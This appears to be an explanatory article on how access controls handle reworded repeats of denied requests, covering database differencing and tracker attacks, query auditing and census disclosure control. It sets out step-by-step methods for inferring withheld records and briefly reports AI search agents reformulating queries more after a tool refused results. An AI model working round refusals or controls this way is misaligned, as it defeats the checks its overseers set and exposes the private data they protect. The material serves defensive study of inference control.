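# Defending access controls against reworded repeats of denied requests

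## What is a reworded repeat of a denied request?

A reworded repeat is a request that differs in wording from one the same person was refused, but would reveal the information that the refusal withheld. For example, someone who is refused a patient's diagnosis by a hospital database might then ask how many patients of that age on that street have a particular disease. Computer scientists have worked on the problem since the 1970s, at first for statistical databases, which hold records on individuals but give some or all of their users only counts, sums and averages. By 2026 it had also become a problem for guardrails, the separate checks that approve or reject a language model's inputs, outputs or actions.

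Here, a request is anything someone asks of a system that controls information. A query is a request written in a formal language such as SQL, the standard database language. The requester is the person or program making the request, and may hold several accounts. A denial, or refusal, is the system's decision not to answer a request or carry out an action.

### What an access control decides

An access control is the part of a system that decides who may have what. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, describes *access control* as the process of "granting or denying specific requests" to obtain and use information. *Data Security* (Denning and Denning, 1979) gives the textbook example. Jones owns a file that Smith may read but only Jones may change, and Cox has no access. When Cox's program tries to open the file, the operating system checks the access list attached to it and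 refuses. Rewording the request would not help Cox, because the system decides by whose name is on the list.

Cox can still get the information through Smith, who is allowed to read the file and so can copy it, "perhaps in code", and give Cox the copy. Denning and Denning do not count this as a defect of access controls, which are meant to regulate access to stored objects, not what happens to the information inside them. That is a fair description of their purpose, but Jones wanted to protect the information.

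Checking each request separately works less well for databases than for operating systems. An operating system can break a complicated operation into accesses to single files and decide on each one. A statistical query uses many records at once, and the user may be allowed to see a sum but none of the numbers that went into it. Dobkin, Jones and Lipton (1979) therefore argued in *Secure Databases* that the decision must also depend on what the system has already told the user. They describe one set of data that the user must not learn and another that the user already knows, from earlier answers or from outside. Each answer adds to the second set. The database has failed once the two sets overlap, and a rule that looks only at the current request does not check for this.

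*A systematic literature review of inference strategies* (Woodall and Brereton, 2010) collects 127 ways a user can work out secret information from information the access control lets them see.

### One salary, four ways of asking again

The example used in the following sections comes from *Diffix* (Francis, Probst Eide and Munz, 2017), which describes a system that sits between an analyst and a database and blurs the answers. A staff table has one row per employee, with columns such as department, gender and salary. The computer science department has 34 people, 33 of them men. The system refuses any statistic about fewer than five people.

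A requester asks for the total salary of the women in computer science. The query set, meaning the records that a statistical query counts, sums or averages over, contains one record. The "total" would be one woman's salary, so the system refuses. The requester still wants the number, and can ask again in four ways:

- **The same words.** "What is the total salary of women in computer science?", a second time.
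- **Other words with the same meaning.** "What is the total salary of computer science staff who are not men?"
- **Several permitted questions whose answers combine.** "What is the total salary of everyone in computer science?", followed by "What is the total salary of the men in computer science?"
- **A different question that identifies the same person.** "What is the total salary of staff who joined in 2019 and hold a doctorate in linguistics?", where she happens to be the only one.

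Repeating a request in the same words doesn't help against a fixed rule about group size. It can help where the response varies between attempts, as with a tired clerk, a language model whose replies differ by chance, or a database that adds fresh random noise each time, so that the mean of many answers approaches the truth. The same words can also make a different request when circumstances change. If four more women join the department, the original question covers five people, and the system answers it because the total no longer reveals anyone's pay. *Dealing with repeat requests*, guidance from the UK's freedom of information regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives a similar example. Someone asks a fire brigade at the end of April how many emergencies it attended "this month", then sends the same sentence at the end of June. The second request is for different information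 because "this month" now means June.

The size rule also denies requests that are reworded without changing their meaning. It counts records and ignores phrasing, so it denies any wording that selects one record. Francis and colleagues point out how easy such rewording is. A requester can add a condition like "age < 1000", which changes the text of a query and excludes nobody. A control that compares texts would treat the result as a new query. A later section gives the formal answer to whether a computer can, in general, tell that two queries mean the same thing. Even the "not men" version is only certain to mean the same thing if the gender column never contains a blank or a third value.

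Combining permitted answers is harder to stop. One question covers 34 people and the other 33, so both pass, and neither has the same meaning as the refused question. Yet subtracting one total from the other reveals the woman's salary, as the next section shows. Decomposition is splitting a refused request into harmless-looking parts and combining the answers. No single request repeats the denied one, so somebody who inspects the requests one at a time, however carefully, will find nothing to refuse.

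"Joined in 2019 with a doctorate in linguistics" and "woman in computer science" have different meanings, but they pick out the same person in this table. In another company's table they would pick out different people. Denning and Denning give an example in which a detailed description identifies a man they call Fenwick. The questioner asks a medical database how many patients are male, aged 45 to 50, married, with two children, a Harvard law degree and a job as a bank vice-president. The answer is 1, so only Fenwick fits. The questioner then asks again with "took drugs for depression" added to the list, and the answer, 1 or 0, shows whether he took them.

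The size rule would also refuse the Fenwick questions and the linguistics question, since each covers one person. A personnel chatbot instructed never to discuss the salary of the woman in computer science would do worse, because a question about a linguist shares neither words nor meaning with that instruction, and the chatbot would need to look her up to see the connection. The size rule can still fail. If the requester knows from office gossip that the woman is the best-paid person in the company, "What is the highest salary in the company?" passes the rule, because it covers every employee, and returns her salary.

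### Controls with and without memory

Systems consult different information before deciding whether to grant a request. *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* (Denning and Schlörer, 1983) sorted the available controls into three classes. The classification is still useful because it depends on what a system stores rather than on a particular technology.

*Memoryless* controls keep no record of earlier queries and no list of approved ones. The rule about five people is memoryless because it counts only the current query set. Another memoryless control refuses any query that names more than a set number of attributes, on the theory that long descriptions single people out, as Fenwick's did. Memoryless controls take few resources to run, and rewording does not defeat the ones that count records. But they cannot connect two permitted queries, because they keep no record of the first.

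*Audit-based* controls keep a history and check each new request against it. The simplest design refuses any query whose records overlap too much with those of an earlier one. This works on the staff table, where the queries about the whole department and about its men share 33 records, so the system answers whichever comes first and refuses the other. But it also makes the database unsuitable for most studies, which need overlapping groups such as everyone, the men, and the women. Denning and Schlörer note that one answer about the entire table would rule out most others, and they dismiss the design as having "no practical interest". A later section covers finer methods, which work out what the answers so far jointly reveal.

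A request history also has to be tied to a particular user. InformIT's *Computer Security and Statistical Databases*, a textbook chapter, lists several weaknesses of overlap control, including the need to keep an up-to-date profile of every user and its failure when several users cooperate. For example, one colleague can ask about the department and another about the men, and neither history will look suspicious. One person with two accounts can do the same.

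*A priori* controls fix in advance which statistics the system may release. Census agencies use them when they publish tables with some cells left blank. For the staff table, the company could release the computer science total but never a breakdown by gender. This protects the woman's salary however a request is worded, because the requester can only choose from a fixed set of statistics. It also withholds the men's total, which describes 33 people and would be harmless on its own. Denning and Schlörer warn that in a database whose contents keep changing, the pattern of blanks soon goes out of date.

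Controls that take past requests into account also exist outside computing. British public authorities may refuse a freedom of information request that would take more than 24 hours of work for central government, or 18 for most other bodies. A requester could try to get round this limit by splitting the request into smaller ones. The ICO's *Requests where the cost of compliance exceeds the appropriate limit (section 12)* explains that the authority can respond by adding together the costs of several requests from one person, or from different people who appear to be acting in concert. This audit-based control covers collusion, and it works tolerably because hours of labour are easy to add up, whereas it is much less clear how to add up what a person has learned.

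### Missed repeats and false alarms

A system that tries to detect reworded repeats can make two kinds of error. A missed repeat is a request that the system answers even though the answer, alone or combined with earlier ones, gives the requester information the system had denied them. A false alarm is a request that the system refuses as a repeat even though the answer would not have revealed that information. In the staff table example, the system misses a repeat if it gives both the department total and the men's total. It raises a false alarm if it refuses to give the total salary of the forty women in chemistry because the request resembles the one about computer science.

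Denning and Schlörer judged controls by roughly these two measures under other names. Their "security" falls as the share of sensitive statistics that a user can infer by getting round the control rises, and their "information loss" counts the harmless statistics that the control withholds unnecessarily. They add that higher security usually means greater information loss. A system can avoid missing any repeats by refusing every request, or avoid false alarms by answering every request. A claim that a method catches 99% of repeats is therefore hard to judge without knowing how many innocent requests it refuses.

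Requests for the same information from different records may not be repeats, as a UK case shows. A Mr Brown asked The National Archives for records about Princess Margaret and an alleged illegitimate child born in 1955. The archive refused to search for records that might not exist, so he picked out relevant-looking records from its catalogue and sent more than 600 requests, each asking for the same information from a different record. The ICO's guidance on repeat requests recounts that the archive treated them as repeats of one another, and that the Information Tribunal disagreed in 2007. The tribunal reasoned that different records would rarely have the same content, and that on the archive's reading a person could search for a subject in one record but never in a second.

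### Honest people ask again too

To the archive, Brown's behaviour looks like an attack, because he answered a refusal with a flood of narrower requests for pieces of the same thing. The tribunal thought the archive should have helped him spread them out over time. British law provides for refused people to reword their requests. The repeat-request rule applies only where the authority has already supplied the information or confirmed that it does not hold it, so someone refused on other grounds may ask again, and the authority must consider the request in the normal way. The ICO's *Section 16*, on the duty to advise and assist, tells authorities to seek clarification of ambiguous requests and to help people reframe those that cost too much. When Sandwell council refused a request on cost and merely invited the applicant to send a more exact one, the ICO ruled that this was too little help.

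People reword denied requests for ordinary reasons, such as having left out a condition, used the wrong name for something, or asked for more than they needed. An analyst preparing a pay-gap report might ask for the salaries of women in computer science, be refused, see why, and ask instead for the salaries of women across all the science departments. The second request rewords the denied one and overlaps with it, but it is also what the five-person rule is supposed to encourage.

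Re-asking is common in chat logs. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to classify the user messages in more than a million ChatGPT conversations. About 26.5% were new attempts at an earlier request with some clarification or feedback added, and another 4.8% repeated the request with nothing new. These figures cover every kind of unsatisfactory reply, not only refusals, so they do not show how often people reword a request after a denial. An earlier study, *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024), also found repeating or rephrasing among the most frequent reactions to a chatbot's answer.

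Programs also reword denied requests. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tested AI agents whose search tool sometimes refused to return results. None of the agents had been asked to get around the refusals. One agent, Search-R1, searched more before answering anyway, going from 2.9 to 4.6 calls in one setting and from 3.5 to 5.2 in another. Claude Sonnet 5.5 also reformulated more, while Claude Opus 5.5 made as many calls as before.

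The usefulness of any detector depends partly on how many reworded requests are attempts to get withheld information. Suppose a system receives 10,000 reworded requests in a day, and 100 of them are such attempts. A detector that catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the others will raise 95 correct alarms and 495 false ones. About five in six of the requests it flags will come from people who have done nothing wrong.

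Examining the wording more closely does not separate honest users from malicious ones. In *Useless but Safe?*, Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations in which a user with an innocent purpose asks something that sounds harmful, gets an unhelpful reply and tries again. Some of the scripted follow-ups only rephrase the request, and a malicious user could send the same words. Across 14 models, the first reply supplied between 10.5% and 37.6% of the harmless information the user needed. That share rose to between 37.0% and 75.2% when the user explained the purpose in later messages, and to between 15.3% and 49.6% when the user only rephrased, protested or hesitated. Harmfulness scores also rose for every model with both kinds of follow-up, although every simulated user was honest. Explaining the purpose worked better than rewording, but a malicious user can make up an explanation.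 Zheng and colleagues knew their users were honest because they had set each user's purpose before the conversation began.

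## How can permitted answers reveal a refused one?

The staff database refuses to give the total salary of the women in computer science, because there is only one. A requester can find her salary anyway with four permitted queries, or with two if they already know she is the only woman.

The requester first asks "How many people work in computer science?" and gets 34, then asks "How many men work in computer science?" and gets 33. Both groups are larger than the minimum of five, so the system answers exactly, and the requester now knows that the department has one woman. Next, they ask for salary totals. The SQL query `SELECT sum(salary) FROM staff WHERE dept = 'CS'` covers all 34 people, and adding `AND gender = 'M'` limits it to the 33 men. If the totals are $3,051,500 and $2,970,000, the difference of $81,500 is the woman's salary.

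This is a differencing attack, which finds a withheld value by subtracting one permitted answer from another. Francis and colleagues, who gave this example, call it an intersection attack, and other writers call it a difference or subtraction attack. It works on any statistic that can be summed across separate groups. If a group splits into two parts with nobody in both, its count is the sum of the two counts, and its total salary is the sum of the two totals. Averages are no safer, because multiplying an average by the number of people gives the total. Here the averages would be almost the same, $89,750 for the department and $90,000 for the men, but 34 × 89,750 − 33 × 90,000 is again $81,500. Maximums can't be summed this way, so if the highest salary in the department equals the highest among the men, the requester learns only that she earns no more than that.

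The two answers can also come from one query on two different days. InformIT's textbook chapter imagines a company that pays new systems analysts $50,000 to $60,000 with a bachelor's degree and $60,000 to $70,000 with a master's. Two analysts join. If the payroll total then rises by more than $130,000, both must have master's degrees. (The textbook has a rise of exactly $130,000, which one of each, both at the top of their scales, would also produce.)

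### Why the size rule also bars very large groups

A minimum group size does little if a requester can ask about everybody else. Suppose the company has 500 employees. "What is the total salary of all staff?" covers 500 people, and "What is the total salary of all staff except the women in computer science?" covers 499. Subtracting the second total from the first gives the same woman's salary.

For this reason, the textbook form of the rule also has an upper limit. If the table has N records and the minimum is k, the system answers only queries whose query set contains between k and N − k records. A query that covers more than N − k people leaves out fewer than k, and subtracting its result from the total for everyone gives a statistic about those few. With 500 employees and a minimum of five, the allowed sizes run from 5 to 495. If k were more than half of N, no size would satisfy both limits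 and the system could not answer any query.

Denning, Denning and Schwartz (1979), in *The Tracker*, illustrate the problem with an invented table of 12 university staff and students. Dodd is the only female computer science professor in the table. The salaries of all 12 people total $194,000, and the salaries of the 11 who are not female computer science professors total $179,000, so Dodd earns $15,000. A limit of 10 people per query would block both queries.

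Read strictly, the limit also blocks any statistic about the whole table. According to InformIT's chapter, real systems usually allow those because users expect to be able to look up a grand total. This exception makes little difference, since a requester can get the grand total by asking about men and about everyone else, then adding the answers.

### Padding a group that is too small

The upper limit does not stop the attack on the computer science department, since 34 and 33 both lie well inside the range from 5 to 495. The requester can't ask about one woman alone, so they ask about her together with 33 men and then subtract the answer for the men. A set of extra records used this way is called a tracker.

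Denning and Schlörer print a small example with 165 records, sorted by two attributes, A and B. Only one record has the second value of A and the fourth value of B. The system withholds that count, and a requester can recover it in four steps:

1. Choose some padding that shares no records with the withheld group. The example uses the records with the first value of A and the fourth value of B.
2. Ask how many records are in the withheld group or the padding. The answer is 8.
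3. Ask how many records are in the padding. The answer is 7.
4. Subtract: 8 − 7 = 1.

Both queries would pass a minimum of five. The same padding works for sums. If the table held salaries, subtracting the total for the seven people from the total for the eight would give one person's pay.

The records used as padding need not resemble the target's. *Security-Control Methods for Statistical Databases* (Adam and Wortmann, 1989) gives an example in which a snooper uses the women in a hospital database to learn about a man who is 42 and works for a company called ABC. Say the hospital has 147 female patients. The snooper asks how many patients are either women or 42-year-old men employed by ABC. If the answer is 148, only one man fits. The snooper then repeats the question with "and diagnosed with schizophrenia" added to the part about the man. The answer is still 148 if he has the diagnosis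 and 147 if he doesn't.

A system that gives only counts can still leak a number such as a salary, although it takes longer. Schlörer worked out this method, and Palme worked out the quicker one, which subtracts sums. In the table of 12 people, where the system answers only about groups of 2 to 10, the count of women who are not computer science professors is 4. To test the guess that Dodd earns $25,000, the requester asks for the number of people who are either in that group or are women earning $25,000. A correct guess would add Dodd to the count, but the answer is still 4, so the guess is wrong. For $15,000 the answer is 5, so that guess is right.

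These attacks require knowing enough about the target to single them out. A requester who knew only that Dodd was a woman in computer science would learn that one of two students earns $15,000, but not which one, because a student called Irons also fits that description. The requester doesn't need to know much, though. Denning and colleagues report Schlörer's finding that ten or fewer characteristics were enough to uniquely identify 98 of 100 randomly chosen records in a medical database. Someone who knows ten facts about a patient can split those facts into two groups in at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, which limits the search for a split that gives query sets of a permitted size.

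### One tracker for every refused query

A tracker built from facts about Dodd can't be used against anyone else. The main result in *The Tracker* is that a requester doesn't need such facts. They can find a single group, which Denning and colleagues call a general tracker, and use it to calculate every refused statistic in the database.

Call the group T. T can be any group with at least 2k and at most N − 2k records. That range is narrower than the one for permitted queries, but still wide. In a company of 500 with a minimum of five, any group of 10 to 490 people will do, so "men" almost certainly qualifies. If T qualifies, so does the group of everyone outside T, because its size lies in the same range.

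The requester first asks for the statistic on T and on everyone outside T, and adds the answers to get Q, the figure for the whole table. Now let C be a refused group with fewer than k members, and write q for the count or sum in question. Then

q(C) = q(C or T) + q(C or not T) − Q

Here "C or T" means everyone who is in C, in T or in both. The two groups on the right of the formula together include everyone in the table once, except the members of C, who are included twice. Subtracting the whole table once therefore leaves C.

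The system will answer both queries. "C or T" contains all of T, so it has at least 2k members. It has fewer than k + (N − 2k) = N − k members, so its size is within both limits. The same reasoning applies to "C or not T". If the refused group is too large, the requester uses the formula on the few people outside it and subtracts the result from Q.

In the table of 12, with k = 2, a general tracker must have 4 to 8 members. There are seven men, so T can be "men". To find Dodd's salary the requester asks about these groups:

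| Group | People | Total salary |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 7 | $104,000 |
| Everyone who is not a man | 5 | $90,000 |
| Men, or female computer science professors | 8 | $119,000 |
| Everyone who is not a man, or female computer science professors | 5 | $90,000 |

Only Dodd fits, because the counts give 8 + 5 − 12 = 1. The same calculation on the salaries gives Dodd's salary, $119,000 + $90,000 − $194,000 = $15,000.

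The choice of "men" did not depend on Dodd, so the requester can use it again for the next person. Jones, a man, is the only administrator in the statistics department, so the total for "men, or administrators in statistics" is the same as the total for men, $104,000. The total for "everyone who is not a man, or administrators in statistics" is $110,000. Jones therefore earns 104,000 + 110,000 − 194,000 = $20,000. After the first two queries, each refused total takes two more queries, and the requester can work through the whole table.

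Finding a general tracker is easy. Denning and colleagues prove that one must exist if the table has at least 4k records and they fall into at least 2k + 1 distinguishable kinds. When the minimum k is five, a table of 20 or more employees in eleven different departments is guaranteed to have one. They also cite Schlörer's calculation that, if the values within each category are equally common, often more than 99% of possible groups are trackers. Under that assumption, a requester could expect to find one by guessing.

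The obvious response is to raise k. When k is more than a quarter of N, no group can meet the condition for a general tracker. Denning and colleagues then use two groups, T and a larger group U that contains it, and get the refused figure from four queries:

q(C) = q(U) + q(C or T) − q(T) − q(U, leaving out anyone who is in both C and T)

This works when k is at most a third of N. In the table of 12 with k = 4, the system answers only queries about 4 to 8 people. If T is mathematicians and U is professors, the four answers about political donations are $1,150, $950, $900 and $1,150, and Dodd's donation is 1,150 + 950 − 900 − 1,150 = $50. When k is more than a third of N, individual trackers like the one that isolated Dodd usually still exist, but the rule then excludes most of the questions a researcher would want to ask.

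Denning and colleagues concluded that a database cannot give exact statistics on any group a user chooses and also keep every individual's data completely secret. Ten years later, Adam and Wortmann found general agreement in the literature that getting round a size rule was "straight forward and cheap". Denning and colleagues' conclusion concerns exact answers, and it assumes that the records do not change during the attack and that the user may define groups freely. The usual remedies relax one of these conditions, for instance by adding noise to the answers or fixing the groups in advance.

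### Comparing each query with the refused one

A system can't prevent this by remembering that it refused "the total salary of women in computer science" and checking whether later queries ask the same thing. Neither the department total nor the men's total means the same as the refused query, so even a perfect check would not match either one to it.

A looser test does not help much. If the system refused every later query that includes Dodd, it would have to refuse the department total, the company total and the average salary of all women, which are the statistics the database exists to provide. If it refused only queries worded like the refused one, it might catch "men, or female computer science professors", which contains the description of Dodd. But the requester can describe the same eight people as "everyone except the women who are not computer science professors". The two queries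 in the running example would also get past this filter, because neither mentions women.

The order of the queries does not affect the result. If the requester asks for the men's total first, the query that completes the attack is the ordinary question "What is the total salary in computer science?" The requester never needs to make the refused request. Someone who knows that the minimum is five can ask for only the two permitted totals, which leaves the system no denial to compare them with. The system can detect the attack only by keeping a history of permitted queries and comparing them with one another to find query sets that differ slightly.

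### The same subtraction in published tables

Statistical offices face this problem even when nobody sends them a query. They leave figures that would describe too few people out of their published tables, but have to assume that readers will subtract one table from another to recover them. For example, one census table might show 212 residents of a village aged 16 to 64, with 30 in poor health. Another table, designed for a different purpose, might show 213 residents aged 16 to 65, with 31 in poor health. The village therefore has one 65-year-old, who is in poor health.

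The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) calls this "disclosure by differencing". *Protecting personal data in Census 2021 results* (2023) describes the risk as someone comparing two or more slightly different datasets to expose a single respondent. ONS is legally responsible for this risk because the Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007 treats information as personal if a reader could deduce someone's identity from it "taken together with any other published information". A table can therefore be lawful when published and cause a breach once a second table comes out.

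An office that publishes a fixed list of tables can do the subtractions itself before release. Scotland's Census did this in 2011, differencing tables against each other as part of its checks. That gets harder when users design their own tables. The Australian Bureau of Statistics (ABS) noted in 2005 that users wanted to define their own areas, and that any system allowing this would have to protect against table differencing. ONS introduced an online table builder for its 2021 census, and acknowledges that users could produce an extremely large number of datasets with it. ONS limits the detail rather than trying to foresee every subtraction, for example by allowing at most four variables at a time for the smallest areas. It also slightly alters some counts, about 14% of them in a typical dataset. In a 2024 comparison of methods, ONS explains that the resulting small inconsistencies between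 tables protect against differencing. A later section describes how such noise works.

Geography causes the most trouble, because public bodies divide up the same land in many ways. ABS's *SSF Guidance Material* (2022) uses the hypothetical example of an office that publishes figures for both school catchments and its standard statistical areas. A catchment and a statistical area may share most of their boundary but differ by a few streets. Subtracting one area's figures from the other's gives the figures for those streets, where only a few households may live.

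Readers can sometimes still work out the figures for a small area when an office withholds them. In another ABS example, a region has five parts and the office withholds the fifth because too few people live there. If the office also publishes the regional total, perhaps in an earlier release, a reader can subtract the other four parts to recover the fifth. ABS says the office must therefore always withhold at least two parts, so that subtraction gives only their sum. Later releases must also not include figures for any larger region that contains only one of the two.

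ABS tells data publishers to compare each new set of regions with those in previous releases, find every overlap, calculate the figures that subtraction would give for it, and judge whether they identify anyone. Mapping software finds the overlaps easily, but judging the risk takes more work because there may be a great many overlaps. ABS prefers small regions that fit exactly inside larger ones, because their boundaries never cross. Similarly, National Records of Scotland drew only one set of its smallest census areas, because subtracting between two overlapping sets could produce figures for areas below the minimum size.

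France's statistical institute, Insee, publishes income data for both map squares and administrative areas, and comparing the two can reveal the income of a few households. Loonis, in *Dissemination of Statistical information in a (200m)2 Grid Dataset*, points out that this can happen with any number of squares and municipalities, not just one of each. Five villages together might cover almost the same ground as a block of 60 squares, with two houses left over. Subtracting one total from the other would then give the combined income of those two houses. There are too many such combinations to check one by one.

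Costemalle (2019), also at Insee, represented the map as a graph, a network whose links record how areas relate to one another, and found ways to shrink it enough for a computer to search the parts that mattered. He applied the method to tax data on 27 million households, divided among 150,000 squares and 35,000 administrative units, and found 10,000 households whose information a reader could have obtained by subtraction. That is about one household in 2,700, few enough for an office to deal with individually once it has identified them.

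European offices now have shared guidance on these checks. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, published *Guidelines for statistical disclosure control methods applied on geo-referenced data* (2025) as an official manual, written by statisticians from several countries. One of them, Möhler (2024), in *Now online*, calls geographical differencing "a classical challenge" for national institutes and says the guidelines treat it in depth and suggest ways to resolve it. These checks can cover only the boundaries that an office knows about. If a local council or a health service publishes figures for the same people using its own map, it creates new overlaps that the office's earlier comparison did not include.

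## Can a system spot the query that would complete a leak?

A system that keeps a history of its answers can work out what a new answer would reveal when combined with the old ones before giving it. Computer scientists call this query auditing. Kenthapadi (2006) describes a live version, in which the system uses the earlier queries, their answers and the new query to decide whether to respond. It refuses if the answer could breach someone's privacy, and otherwise gives the exact answer.

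Shmatikov's lecture slides, *Query Auditing*, contrast this online auditing with offline auditing, which checks a log after the answers have gone out. *Auditing SQL Queries* (Motwani, Nabar and Thomas, 2008) addresses the offline problem. Its audit takes a batch of answered queries and decides whether the batch is suspicious with respect to a forbidden view, a part of the database that should have stayed confidential, such as the salaries of women in computer science. Motwani and colleagues found that definitions of "suspicious" differ in how much disclosure they are guaranteed to detect and in how feasible they are to check. An offline audit can establish that a leak happened, but preventing the leak takes an online audit.

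### Limiting how many records two queries share

Overlap control allows any two query sets to share at most r records, which blocks pairs such as the department total and the men's total. Dobkin and colleagues calculated how much harder this makes an attack on a simplified database that answers only sums over exactly k records.

To isolate one of the k values in a query, the requester has to cancel the other k − 1. A value can cancel only if it also appears in another query, and each further query can share at most r values with the first, so the attack needs at least 1 + (k − 1)/r queries. For groups of 100 people, an overlap limit of 99 allows the usual two-query attack, a limit of 10 raises the minimum to 11 queries, and a limit of 1 raises it to 100. A requester who already knows some of the salaries, such as their own, has fewer to cancel and may need fewer queries.

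A small enough table is completely safe under this rule, because each new query has to bring in people whom the earlier ones left out. If every query covers five people and no two share more than one, no series of queries can expose a value in a table of fewer than 15 people. With 21 people, Dobkin and colleagues give an attack that takes nine queries:

1. Set the target aside and arrange the other 20 people in a grid of four rows and five columns.
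2. Ask for the total salary of each row. That takes four queries, each covering five people.
3. Ask for the total salary of each column together with the target. That takes five queries, each covering four people from the grid and the target.
4. Add up the five column answers and subtract the four row answers. Everyone in the grid cancels, and five times the target's salary remains.

A row and a column share one person, two columns share only the target, and two rows share nobody, so every query stays within the limit. Adam and Wortmann concluded that, for typical group sizes and limits, the minimum number of queries needed is not a practical obstacle. The grid attack assumes that the requester can put any five people in a query. This is easy if the system accepts lists of named records and harder if it accepts only descriptions.

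Honest users lose far more than attackers do, because most studies need overlapping groups. Once the system has answered a question about all 500 employees, it can answer only queries about r people or fewer. If r is below the minimum group size, it can answer nothing else.

Overlap between queries is also a poor guide to danger. Dobkin and colleagues describe a table of nine political donors and 12 donation totals, grouped by industry, party leaning, region, and how much favour the administration showed the donor. Each total covers three donors, but together the totals imply all nine individual amounts, including the first donor's $60,000. Detecting this takes algebra, because the sizes of the groups and how much they overlap are not enough to show it.

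### The audit expert

Chin and Ozsoyoglu (1982), in *Auditing and Inference Control in Statistical Databases*, had the system do the algebra itself. Their method for sums, the audit expert, treats each answer as an equation in which the unknowns are people's salaries. In outline, it handles a new query like this:

1. Write the query as a row of numbers with one column per person, putting 1 for everyone in the query set and 0 for everyone else.
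2. Combine this row with the stored rows from earlier queries, adding and subtracting multiples of rows to turn as many entries as possible into zeros. This is the usual way of solving simultaneous equations.
3. If the new row becomes all zeros, the answer already follows from earlier answers, so give it.
4. If any row now has a single 1 and zeros everywhere else, the answer would expose that person's salary, so refuse it and restore the old rows.
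5. Otherwise, answer the query and store the new rows.

Suppose three people have salaries x1, x2 and x3 of $50,000, $60,000 and $70,000. A requester asks for the total of each pair in turn.

| Query | Row | Rows after reduction | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 + x2 | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | Answer: $110,000 |
| x2 + x3 | 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, −1 and 0, 1, 1 | Answer: $130,000 |
| x1 + x3 | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0 and 0, 1, 0 and 0, 0, 1 | Refuse |

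After two answers, the requester knows that x1 is $20,000 less than x3 and that x2 and x3 add up to $130,000. Many sets of salaries fit, since any change to x3 can be balanced by changes to the others. Answering the third query would reveal all three salaries. Subtracting the stored row 1, 0, −1 from the new row 1, 0, 1 leaves 0, 0, 2, so twice x3 would equal $120,000 + $20,000, and x3 would be $70,000. Each query covers two people, and any two queries share only one person, so a minimum group size of two and an overlap limit of one would have allowed all three.

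The audit expert stops the differencing attack on the computer science department in the same way. The row for the department total has 34 ones and the row for the men's total has 33. Subtracting the second row from the first leaves a single 1 in the woman's column, so the audit expert refuses whichever query comes second. It also stops trackers, because their formulas only add and subtract permitted sums.

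Rewording a query does not change the audit expert's decision, because every phrasing that selects only the woman in computer science produces the same row. If the system has already answered a query, a reworded version reduces to zeros and reveals nothing new. If the system has refused a query, a reworded version will always fail for the same reason, because further answers can only add to what the requester knows. The audit expert needs only the list of records that each query selects, a complete history, and data that do not change. It does not have to establish that two queries mean the same thing.

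### Storage, time and updates

A history of every query would keep growing, but the audit expert stores only the reduced rows. Denning and Schlörer explain that, for a table of N people, it never needs more than N − 1 rows, however many queries it has answered. Chin and Ozsoyoglu presented this finite storage as the practical advance and suggested the method for small databases.

Updating the rows takes time proportional to N², or roughly 250,000 basic steps per query for a company of 500 and a trillion for a table of a million people. Two restrictions reduce this time. The first is to fix the list of permitted queries in advance. *Towards a Practical Auditing Method for the Prevention of Statistical Database Compromise* finds that the audit expert then needs much less time and storage and can handle large databases. The second is to sort the table and allow only queries about consecutive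 records, such as everyone aged 30 to 40. Adam and Wortmann report that the time per query for these range queries grows only in proportion to N, as long as there have been fewer than N queries. This is because each answer is the difference between two running totals. For example, the total for records 5 to 9 is the running total at record 9 minus the running total at record 4. Each answer therefore links two running totals, and a salary leaks when the links connect two neighbouring ones.

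Updates cause more trouble. According to Shieh and Lin (1999), the audit scheme has to forbid changes to the database, because its time and storage would otherwise grow without limit. Each pay rise creates a new unknown, since the old and new salaries may both be secret and the earlier answers still include the old one. Payroll databases need updates, so an auditor would have to work on a frozen copy, perhaps one for each year, and the copies would contain many of the same people with nearly the same salaries.

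### Leaks short of an exact value

The audit expert checks only for exact values, and Denning and Schlörer note that it does not control approximate disclosure. In the example with three people, it allows the first two answers. But a requester who knows that nobody at the company earns less than $48,000 can then work out that x2 is between $48,000 and $62,000 and x3 is between $68,000 and $82,000, which may be all a curious colleague wanted to know.

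An auditor can catch such leaks by calculating the highest and lowest value that each person's salary could have, given all the answers so far, and refusing any query that would narrow a range too much. Linear programming, a standard method for finding the extremes of a quantity under linear constraints, can calculate these ranges, but earlier systems reworked the whole set of past answers for every new query. *An Efficient Online Auditing Approach to Limit Private Data Disclosure* proposes storing the ranges in a compact form and adjusting them for each new answer, and presents this as the first practical solution for auditing ranges.

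The audit expert also allows sums over two people, either of whom could subtract their own salary from the total to learn the other's. Adam and Wortmann rate its robustness against outside knowledge as very low for this reason, although an administrator can enter what a user already knows. In the example, if the requester is the first employee, the administrator can enter the row 1, 0, 0 at the start. The query x1 + x2 then reduces to 0, 1, 0, and the system refuses it. This protects only against knowledge the administrator has thought of.

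Other kinds of statistic need their own rules. Suppose the highest salary among Ann and Ben is $90,000, and the highest among Ann and Carl is $40,000. Ann earns at most $40,000, so Ben must earn $90,000. The row method doesn't apply here because neither answer is a sum. Shmatikov gives a test for maximums. The most a person could earn is the lowest maximum among the queries that include them. A query exposes somebody if exactly one person in it could have earned its maximum. Dobkin and colleagues prove that medians can also leak. If the system gives the median of any five records and all values differ, at most 11 queries are enough to find one record's value in a table of seven or more.

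### Yes-or-no data

Many secrets are yes-or-no facts, such as whether a patient has a disease. A count of the patients who have it is a sum of ones and zeros. The audit expert can miss an exact leak from such counts because it allows each value to be any size, as a salary could be, and ignores the fact that it must be 0 or 1.

Shmatikov illustrates this with three counts. Call the four patients W, X, Y and Z:

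- One of W, X and Y has the disease.
- One of Y and Z has it.
- One of X and Z has it.

The second and third counts imply that X and Y have the same status, since each is the opposite of Z. If both had the disease, the first count would be at least 2, so neither has it, and W and Z do. The row method would find no row with a single 1, because it allows fractional values such as 0.3 for X and Y, 0.7 for Z and 0.4 for W. Sometimes a single answer is enough. If a requester asks how many of two patients have the disease and the answer is 2, both do.

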